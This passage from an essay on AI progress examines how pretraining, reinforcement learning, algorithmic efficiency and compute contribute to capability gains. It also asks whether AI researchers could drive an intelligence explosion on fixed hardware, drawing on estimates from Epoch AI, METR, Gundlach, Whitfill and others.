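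A flat loss can also hide progress in pretraining itself. A lab with better methods can train a smaller model of the same quality, which is cheaper to run, without lowering the loss. Labs have strong reasons to do this because they run the model constantly during reinforcement learning and again for every customer. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports that labs train frontier models up to 100 times past the point that the Chinchilla results recommend.

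### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into writing the attempts that a model learns from. The most systematic public study of how results grow with that compute is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on it. Their results fit an S-shaped curve better than the power law of pretraining:

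R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

R0 is the score before training, A is the ceiling that the score approaches, Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60%, Cmid is 100 units and B is 1:

| Compute | Score | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 24% | |
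| 100 units | 40% | 16 points |
| 1,000 units | 56% | 16 points |
| 10,000 units | 60% | 3 points |

The same tenfold increase helps a lot in the middle of the curve and very little near the top. Khatri and colleagues also found that many details of the method change how fast a run approaches its ceiling without moving the ceiling much. A lab close to the top therefore needs a better method, harder problems or a stronger base model, because more chips for the same recipe will mostly be wasted. The curve predicted the result of a 100,000 GPU-hour run well. But a cluster of 200,000 GPUs does that much computing in half an hour, so it isn't certain that the curve holds at the scale of the largest labs.

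Ord's 2025 estimate relies on charts that OpenAI released with o1. In those charts, accuracy on a mathematics contest rose with the logarithm of both reinforcement-learning compute and inference compute, but half as steeply for reinforcement learning. Ten times the reinforcement-learning compute therefore raises accuracy about as much as 3.2 times the inference compute (the square root of ten). Matching a hundredfold increase in inference compute would take 10,000 times the reinforcement-learning compute.

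Labs could afford multiples like that at first because they were spending almost nothing on reinforcement learning. If a lab spends 99 units of compute on pretraining and 1 on reinforcement learning, multiplying the 1 by a hundred only about doubles its total, from 100 to 199. The next tenfold increase raises the total to 1,099, about 5.5 times what it was. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the lab's whole training budget. If labs have already reached this point, as Sutskever had heard, some of the rapid progress since 2024 came from a one-time catch-up in reinforcement learning compute.

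The jump from o1 to o3 is a rough check on these returns. When OpenAI released o3, it said it had used ten times as much training compute as for o1. On Anthropic's index, o3 scored 6.5 points higher than o1, while o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o. The smaller gain from o1 to o3, despite the extra compute, is consistent with diminishing returns. However, OpenAI also changed its methods and data between the two models, and an index point may not mean the same thing at 130 as at 149.

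A lab pays for pretraining once but pays for reasoning every time somebody asks a question, so a benchmark record that depends on very long reasoning may be too expensive to matter in practice. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that most recent gains probably don't depend on reasoning that expensive. A reader of the post proposed checking whether the cost of running the models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the length of the tasks does.

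Suppose the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles every seven months. If the cost per task doubles at the same rate, the cost of an hour of human-equivalent work stays constant. If the cost per task instead doubles every four months, then after two years tasks are about 11 times as long and cost 64 times as much, so each hour of human-equivalent work costs about six times as much. Progress of that sort would have to stop when the model cost more than a person doing the same work, unless chips got cheaper quickly enough to make up the difference.

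### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning arrived while OpenAI's loss was flat, so capability could have sped up without any help from pretraining. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used four measures to test whether it had: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

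Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a definite date. Almost any flexible curve can fit past data, so the researchers judged the curves by their forecasts. They fitted each curve to the data up to a certain point, predicted later results, then added the next observation and did the same again. The main score was the forecast error over the following six months. The broad conclusions held when they repeated the analysis using each of four ways of choosing models.

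Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began growing 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

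WeirdML was the exception because a single straight line fitted its results best, with no sign of acceleration. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that labs haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models appeared, so it might have missed an acceleration.

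Capability began improving faster in 2024, about two years before OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling faster, so the change in loss can't have caused the earlier speedup. Heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and models that write out their reasoning all appeared within a few months of each other, and Epoch AI couldn't separate their effects. Each uses more compute, but labs had to work out how to build them before they could introduce them.

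The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning works best on such problems, and labs have concentrated on them. Epoch AI warns that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. Its study also came too early to include most of the models behind the recent fall in loss. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarizes a later METR investigation at Anthropic, which put progress at roughly twice its earlier pace.

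### Loss, benchmark indices and task length

Loss is the available measure that most closely tracks the effect of pretraining compute. It changes smoothly, it can still distinguish between models that answer nearly every benchmark question correctly, and Kaplan agrees that labs can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a falling loss can result from more chips, better data or a better design, and the loss alone doesn't show which. Losses also aren't comparable between labs that use different test data, and when loss is near its minimum, a tiny improvement may correspond to a large gain in ability.

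Benchmark indices include everything a lab does to a model, reinforcement learning among the rest. For its mathematics index, Epoch AI estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty b and a slope a for each question, and set the chance of a correct answer to

P = σ(a × (θ − b))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. With a slope of 1, a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers correctly half of the time. One unit higher, it succeeds 73% of the time, and two units higher 88%. Epoch AI then stretched the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150. The scale puts models that took different tests on one line, but a 10-point gain has no fixed meaning in useful work, and the result depends on which benchmarks go in.

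Results for Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, show how much measured progress depends on the mix of tasks in the index. Benjamin Todd noted in a review that spring, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Mythos made about six months' progress in two months on Anthropic's version of the index, while outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch AI's version. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's version contains more coding tasks in which a model acts on its own, and that mathematics counts for more at the top of Epoch AI's version.

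Todd thought the jump was most likely due to chance or an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model around five times as large. If a larger run caused the jump, that would be good evidence that more compute still improves capability. But it would also have brought forward some later progress, because a lab can't make such a jump every two months.

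Task length is easier to grasp than an index score, but less precise than it looks. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, which left METR little evidence of its upper limit. For Mythos, Todd extrapolated a time horizon of about 40 hours, longer than any task in the test. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

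In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that real work is much messier than benchmark tasks, and cites OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. From June to October, the length of tasks that AI completed with 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. METR's test can still be useful for comparing models, but success on a 12-hour benchmark task doesn't show that a model can do 12 hours of an employee's job.

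Isolating the effect of compute would take an experiment that varies only compute. Whitfill and colleagues came closest by comparing Llama and Qwen models of different sizes, but the largest of those models were well short of today's frontier.

Patel and Han ran the complementary experiment, which was also a small version of the test Beren had proposed. They combined a published model recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public training data from each year, and trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on a fixed text would favor whichever data resembled it. Over those years, better data reduced the compute needed 12.0-fold, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. The two gains hardly interacted, so they multiply to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. This is lower than the threefold yearly gain that most forecasts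 assume.

The largest known training run used about 50 million times as much compute as theirs, and Patel and Han doubt that the split carries over to that scale. A small model has little capacity and gains a lot from carefully chosen text, while a very large one can train on plenty of mediocre text without much harm. They also argue that better model designs mattered mainly because they made huge runs possible, by keeping training stable and fitting it into the available memory. An experiment that measures the compute saved at a small scale misses that benefit.

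In its work on the Epoch AI index, Epoch AI uses statistics to separate the effect of compute from that of better software. It combines capability scores with estimates of each model's training compute, and attributes whatever compute doesn't explain to better software. The two effects are hard to tell apart because compute has grown and methods have improved together for years. Labs also rarely publish compute figures for their closed models any more.

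According to a figure from Kaplan reported by IT之家, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, many of them far less. Grok 4 had taken about 5 × 10^26 a year earlier. A fivefold annual increase from there would give a run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in mid-2026, at least 25 times as much as most Claude models used. Mythos may well have used more than the other Claude models. A smaller Claude model may also have learned from the outputs of a larger one, and the figure leaves out the larger model's compute. Even so, ranking the models of 2026 by the size of their final training runs would have badly underrated Anthropic's.

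## Whether better algorithms themselves depend on compute

If better methods can replace chips, as the small training runs behind most Claude models of 2026 suggest, a lab with little compute has a way to keep up. This works fully only if the methods save as much in a small run as in a large one and researchers can find them without large experiments. Most published estimates of algorithmic progress assume equal savings and don't measure how hard the methods were to find.

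### How fast methods improve

The simplest way to estimate algorithmic progress is to take a fixed score and measure how quickly the least compute used to train a model that reaches it has fallen. By one such measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

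Estimates of algorithmic progress can vary greatly with the score chosen as the target. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found that the compute needed to classify 60% of test images correctly halved every 7.7 months. For 84% it halved every 5.4 months, and for 88% every three weeks, which would be a gain of about 250,000 times a year. Only the strongest recent models came close to 88%, so that trend rests on a handful of results. An older method may also level off below the chosen score, however much compute it uses.

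The alternative is a statistical model that tries to separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted one to hundreds of language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, writes it as

L = E + A / (N · qN)^α + B / (D · qD)^β

L is the loss, E its floor, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factors qN and qD measure how efficiently a given year's methods use each parameter and token, and both are assumed to grow at a constant rate. On this fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year (usually rounded to three) and about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

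Loss leaves out much of what labs do to a model, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to put 179 models on one scale. They related a model's capability C to its training compute F by

C = k · ln F + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within the same generation of Meta's Llama, because those share the same methods. The average over three generations was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain in efficiency was e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times.

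This result is very sensitive to k. The yearly gain is fourfold with the slope from Llama 2 and twentyfold with the slope from Llama 3.1, and the full range is 1 to 50 times a year. Anson Ho's tenfold guess, in an Epoch AI essay on software progress, is higher because he tries to include post-training, for which labs publish almost no compute figures.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency |
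|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining loss | 3 times |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | All stages of training | 3.5 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability across many benchmarks | 6 times (1 to 50) |
| Anson Ho's guess, 2026 | All stages of training | 10 times (80% range 2 to 50) |

Over five years, a threefold annual gain multiplies efficiency by 243, and a tenfold annual gain multiplies it by 100,000. Ho calls the evidence shoddy but still thinks efficiency grows severalfold each year, partly because very different approaches support that conclusion. For example, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on the MMLU exam questions after about the same amount of training compute, which works out to an efficiency gain of two to five times a year.

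All of these estimates rest on AI models that labs chose to build, and Whitfill explains how this can bias them. The 2024 model assumes that every lab has equally good methods in a given year, but some labs are ahead, and a lab decides how much data and compute to use after seeing how well its methods work in small tests. If the labs with the best methods also train on the most data, the model attributes gains from methods to data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If a lab with excellent methods stops at a modest amount of data because it is already winning, the model attributes too little of the gain to data and overestimates algorithmic progress.

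Some evidence suggests that the estimate of progress is too high. In experiments that hold the methods constant, the exponent on data (β in the formula) is about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the 2024 model. The estimate of progress divides by this exponent, so the exponential growth rate could be nine times too high. Dividing that rate by nine would reduce a threefold yearly gain to 13% a year. Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the studies differ in many other ways, and the 2024 paper attributes its low exponent to the size of the models in its data. But Ho, a co-author of that paper, has conceded that the criticism could be devastating.

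### Rebuilding the 22,000-fold gain

Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researchers set the amount of compute themselves. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to rebuild the 22,000-fold gain from its parts. Hans Gundlach, who led the work at MIT, also co-wrote *Meek Models*.

The team began with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and swapped one component at a time for an alternative, often the older one it had replaced. They measured how much compute each variant needed to reach the same loss. Compute fell by a factor of 1.87 when the step that rescales a layer's numbers came before the layer instead of after it. A better optimizer (the rule that adjusts the parameters during training) cut compute by a factor of 1.67, a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44, and a newer activation function by 1.17. Three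 common learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5%.

The gains also overlapped. If the separate gains from four of the newer components had multiplied, they would have cut the compute 3.55-fold, but the measured gain was 1.33-fold. The team likens testing components separately to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car would run worse than a Model T ever did, so the test would exaggerate how much of the progress came from engines. They then added the largest change, the move to the Transformer from the LSTM, an earlier kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. The combined gain was 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

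The team couldn't test better data, better tokenizers or mixture of experts (a design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each token), so it took estimates for these from other work. With generous values for all three, the total reached 76-fold, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

To look for the rest, they trained LSTMs and Transformers at many sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters up to 20–29 million, and fitted a scaling law to each design. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer, so ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 14% for an LSTM and 19% for a Transformer. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the saving. If the fitted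 curves hold at larger scales, the Transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at the compute typical of 2017 and had reached the hundreds by 2023.

The other change that depends on scale is the Chinchilla correction, in which Hoffmann and colleagues revised the advice of Kaplan and colleagues on how to split compute between parameters and training text. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the value of this correction instead of measuring it. They assumed the Chinchilla law is true and worked out how much compute a lab wastes by following the older advice. By their formula, the correction cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and 18 at 10^24.

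The middle of those three figures is the compute that the team's trend for notable models gives for 2023. At that scale, their reconstruction looks like this:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer, with the older split | 352 times | 72% |
| Chinchilla's split of parameters and text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they counted, including mixture of experts | 2.6 times | 12% |
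| All together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The shares are on a log scale because the gains multiply. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total. The 22,000 figure is still 6.5 times the 3,360 figure, and the team suggests that better data, better tokenizers and many smaller ideas may explain the difference.

### Efficiency that comes from scaling up

The reconstruction implies that part of what looks like algorithmic progress is a delayed effect of buying more chips. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives the example of a field that switches from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018, then keeps building bigger models without improving its methods further. If the Transformer's advantage is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at that of 2018, the usual calculation would show a tenfold algorithmic gain over those seven years.

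The answer also depends on which algorithm is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers with mixture of experts. The efficiency of these models rises by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so relative to those there is no progress.

Most of the famous gain disappears at a small scale. At around 10^16 FLOP, the team finds that methods may have improved only about 20-fold over the decade, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give for hardware. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an earlier version of the paper put the gain between 2017 and 2025 at 21,400-fold given the actual growth in compute, but at 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Almost all of that 155-fold gain came from the Transformer.

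If the finding holds at larger scales, these methods favor labs with many chips, but the larger lab's lead won't necessarily keep growing. Suppose one lab has ten times the compute of another. The larger lab's reducible loss is 14% lower than the smaller lab's if both use LSTMs, and 19% lower if both use Transformers. After the switch, the advantage stays at 19% as long as the ratio of compute stays at ten. It would keep growing only if researchers kept finding methods with steeper curves. The changes to the Transformer since 2017 that the team tested raised the exponent only slightly, from 0.089 to 0.093.

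The weakest point of the reconstruction is how far it extrapolates. Ho notes that the LSTM runs in the earlier version stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so reaching 1.3 × 10^22 means extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Over that range, small errors in the exponents can change the result greatly. Gundlach and colleagues recalculated the total gain with the gap between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller than they measured. The gain ranges from 485 to 35,860 times if the curves are fixed to the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, and from 17 to 2.16 million times without that anchor. The same two changes account for most of the gain in all these cases, so that conclusion is much more robust than the figure of 3,360. But it covers only the changes the team counted, and the total excludes better data and everything since 2023.

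The comparison may also understate how well LSTMs can scale with better settings. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while the team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Ho adds that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale, and that it can't explain why models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks better data explains those improvements more easily.

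Other work supports the general finding. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a University of Chicago group's tests on a reduced version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three improvements that work at any size together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5, far less than the 10 to 50 times or more that the group attributes in its survey to methods that need scale. Forethought points out that mixture of experts, which Gundlach's team counted as a constant factor of two, probably saves more at larger scale. One paper estimates a sevenfold saving at 10^22 FLOP and another a twentyfold saving at 10^20, and in both the saving grows with compute.

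Nobody has published a curve of this kind for reinforcement learning. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale, because a model must already solve some of its problems before training can reinforce the successes. With small models, performance levels off at a much lower level. Some other improvements may help less as scale increases. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which reports that filtering the training text helps at small scale but that with enough compute it is best not to filter.

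A lab short of chips can still use methods that depend on scale if it has enough compute for one fairly large run. DeepSeek trained V3 in about 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta used about 31 million, on faster chips, for the largest Llama 3.1. According to Josephson, the improvements that helped DeepSeek most were ones that work best at scale. Dependence on scale therefore mainly disadvantages those who can't do large runs at all, such as university groups.

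### What the yearly figures count

Byrnes, who admits to having no experience of training language models, argues that the well-known figures for algorithmic progress measure different things. Byrnes attributes the 2024 model's eight-month halving time mostly to scaling up the Transformer and correcting the split between parameters and text, and the threefold yearly fall in the cost of running a model of a given quality mainly to distillation. Dario Amodei's guess of a fourfold yearly gain in training efficiency would imply a factor of about 16,000 over seven years, which Byrnes does not find credible.

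Byrnes suspects that part of Amodei's figure counts the same gain twice. Suppose a lab runs its chips at 60% of their peak speed. It then triples its stock of chips, and the rate falls to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to connect. When its engineers get the rate back to 60%, they raise the new cluster's output 1.5-fold, and the company may well count that as an algorithmic gain. But the lab's useful computing power has only tripled, so multiplying the tripled chips by the 1.5-fold gain gives 4.5, which is too high. This work never ends because the hardware keeps changing, but it can't produce endless growth, since no chip can run above 100% of its peak.

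Excluding these effects, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, Byrnes guesses that improvements to the core learning method have saved less than a factor of ten in compute since 2018, or about 30% a year. The guess also excludes better data, reinforcement learning and techniques that let models handle long documents, all of which Byrnes considers important but hard to express as a saving in compute.

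As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Training nanochat seven years later cost $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could explain a factor of 6, better data 8, better core methods 5 and hardware-specific engineering 2.5, which multiply to 600. The split is a guess, so it shows only that this explanation is possible, though the factor of 5 for core methods is close to the 3.7 that Patel and Han measured.

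The distinction between new methods and added scale matters most for forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research while the supply of chips barely grows. These forecasts depend on a ratio usually called r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They predict an intelligence explosion if r is high enough. If some past gains came from scaling up old ideas, an r estimated from those gains is too high for a period in which nobody can scale up.

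Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the argument but thinks the effect is small, because labs probably don't measure progress against the methods of a decade ago. In an invented example, a lab trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the lab records a roughly threefold gain. To remove the effect of the larger run, the lab should train a model with its 2026 methods on only 10^25 FLOP and see how much compute the 2025 methods need to match it. If they need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the real gain at constant compute is 2.5 times. The correction is modest because it covers only one year of scaling up.

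The figures from the LSTM experiments allow a rough check. If a method's advantage doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, and training compute grows fivefold a year, scaling up alone would multiply the method's measured gain by about 30 over seven years. If a lab updates its baseline every four months, scaling can increase the gain by at most about 17% before the method becomes part of the baseline.

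Davidson's argument weakens the objection to forecasts based on the labs' internal figures, but not the objection to the public estimate of 22,000-fold, which does compare methods a decade apart. The argument also depends on a guess about how companies measure progress, which is why Davidson asks them to publish the comparison at constant compute. Cunningham and colleagues similarly ask for estimates of efficiency at several scales. They read Gundlach's results as showing that pretraining methods have improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier.

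### The compute it takes to find a method

A method that helps only in large runs may still take little compute to discover. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tests this on 36 innovations used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett used the paper that introduced it to estimate the total compute of the experiments and the combined speed of the hardware.

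Most of the compute figures are small by today's standards. The original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight GPUs. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no compute, because they only rearrange the arithmetic without changing the result. Some of these still needed many chips at once, such as a technique for spreading a model across machines that took the equivalent of about 50 H100s to test.

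Barnett then estimated that researchers could still have developed about half of the innovations if no project could have used more compute than GPT-2's training run. The share is about the same under a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which already have enough hardware for such research.

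The count gives every innovation equal weight, but the two that dominate Gundlach's reconstruction needed very different amounts of compute. The Transformer fits easily within the limit of eight H100s, while the Chinchilla correction took more than 400 trained models. Byrnes suggests that the mistake Chinchilla corrected survived until 2022 because it did little harm while training runs were small and was expensive to detect.

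Barnett's figures also understate the compute that research takes. They include only published experiments, leaving out failed ideas and most of the later work that checks whether a method still helps at full size. They also cover only open models, so the private discoveries of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are missing. On the other hand, researchers with limited compute would probably have used it more carefully.

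Discovery is also taking more compute. The amount used to develop the innovations grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. If that continued to 2028, a typical innovation would need around 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, which any serious AI company could supply but most universities could not. Training compute at the frontier is growing faster still, so the compute behind a typical published innovation is a shrinking fraction of what a leading lab uses for one final training run.

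Josephson is less confident that small experiments are enough, because some methods look useless until the models are large. In 2019, for example, Noam Shazeer proposed multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs as it reads. It showed little benefit in tests on the small models of the time but later became important for large ones. Davidson had objected earlier that researchers can extrapolate from small tests, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few labs can afford frontier runs. Josephson replied that the meaning of "small" has changed. A test on a few hundred H100s is small next to a frontier run, but it costs far more than independent researchers can afford and is large enough to reveal most effects of scale.

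More compute may also make good ideas easier to recognize. Forethought imagines that nobody had found the Transformer before 2026. At today's scale, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM a hundredfold, so researchers could hardly overlook it. In 2017, the advantage was smaller, and researchers could see it only if they built the Transformer well. On this view, a lab with more chips needs less skill in choosing ideas.

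The best evidence for progress without more compute comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the time fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 recorded steps. METR puts the total speedup at 33-fold, or roughly fivefold a year. That is much faster than the small-scale progress in Gundlach's experiments, though those counted FLOP rather than minutes. Part of the speedup came from using the hardware better, and Byrnes notes that one update to a standard software library made training 9% faster. An early program also has more room for improvement than a mature one, so later steps may be harder to find.

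Volunteers in the speedrun kept finding improvements for two years without using bigger models, though their results don't show how many of the 82 steps would help a run millions of times larger. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each 1% of speedup took about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, and that most of those hours went into ideas that failed. Training runs last only minutes, so the contest has been limited mainly by people's time.

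## Whether AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips

If AI systems could do the work that takes up the NanoGPT volunteers' time, a lab might speed up its research without buying more hardware. Many people in the industry expect this, and some expect software alone to drive an intelligence explosion, with progress accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. This would also matter for the race between labs. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei's remark that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" once AI helps to build smarter AI.

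### When better methods pay for the next ones

The expectation rests on a threshold. Whitfill and Wu write the improvement of methods as

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · R^λ

In the equation dA/dt = θ · A^φ · R^λ, A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some work. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects the next step. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, θ · A^(φ−1) · R^λ. If φ is below 1, that rate falls as methods improve unless the lab keeps adding effort, which labs have done by hiring people and buying chips.

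If AI systems can do everything a human researcher does, and better methods reduce the compute needed to run models as well as to train them, a lab that doubles its algorithmic efficiency can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Research effort then grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(φ+λ−1). Progress accelerates by itself if φ + λ is above 1. Forecasters usually write the same condition as λ / (1 − φ) > 1. This fraction, called r in Davidson's debate about scale, is the return to research, meaning the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%.

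If φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, the return is 1.2, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 7% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, efficiency reaches infinity in the formula after seven and a half years, so something outside the formula would have to stop the growth. If λ is 0.4 instead, the return is 0.8, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, and progress slows down even though AI does all the research. A small difference in λ, which nobody has measured well, therefore determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

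### How well researchers replace experiments

This calculation treats research effort as if it consisted only of researchers. They also need experiment compute, and a lab can't learn whether an idea works without testing it. Economists describe how two inputs combine with a production function. The one Whitfill and Wu use has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily researchers can stand in for chips:

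R = [γ · E^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

In the formula, E is experiment compute, L is the number of researchers, human or AI, and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes E^γ · L^(1−γ). Doubling both inputs doubles research effort at any value of σ, so the elasticity matters when only one input grows.

The table gives the growth in research effort when both inputs have equal weight. In the last column, the lab uses a fifth of its experiment chips to run the extra AI researchers.

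| Elasticity σ | 10 times the researchers, same chips | 100 times the researchers, same chips | 10 times the researchers, a fifth fewer chips for experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.0 times | 1.0 times | 0.8 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | 4.1 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments is 0.5, even an unlimited supply of researchers can at most double research effort, because experiments become the bottleneck. Near 0, the two are needed in fixed proportions, so additional researchers have nothing to do and waste chips. At 2, better planning makes up for many missing experiments.

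The threshold for an explosion also depends on the elasticity. When the elasticity is above 1, the condition is still φ + λ > 1. At exactly 1, only the researchers' share of the work feeds back, so the condition becomes φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1. The example with φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.6 meets the first condition but not the second, because with equal weights the sum is 0.8. Below 1, an explosion requires φ > 1, meaning that every discovery makes the next proportional gain easier. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion.

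### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from how labs have responded to prices. Renting computing power has become much cheaper relative to a researcher's wage. If chips can easily replace people, labs should have responded by buying far more compute per employee. If they can't, that ratio should have changed little. The data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

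The simple version produced an elasticity of 2.58, which means that if wages double relative to the price of compute, a lab uses six times as much compute per employee. Researchers and chips would then be good substitutes, and an explosion in AI progress would be possible on fixed hardware.

The alternative version assumes that experiments must grow with the models they are meant to improve. Researchers may learn little about GPT-4 from a trial run of a size that taught them a lot about GPT-2. The scarce input is therefore the number of experiments a lab can run near the size of its largest model, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments.

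The two versions give different results because one uses the price of compute and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Compute became cheaper relative to wages, and labs spent a larger share of their budgets on it, as buyers do when two inputs are good substitutes. But training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell, so a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as buyers do when they can't replace something.

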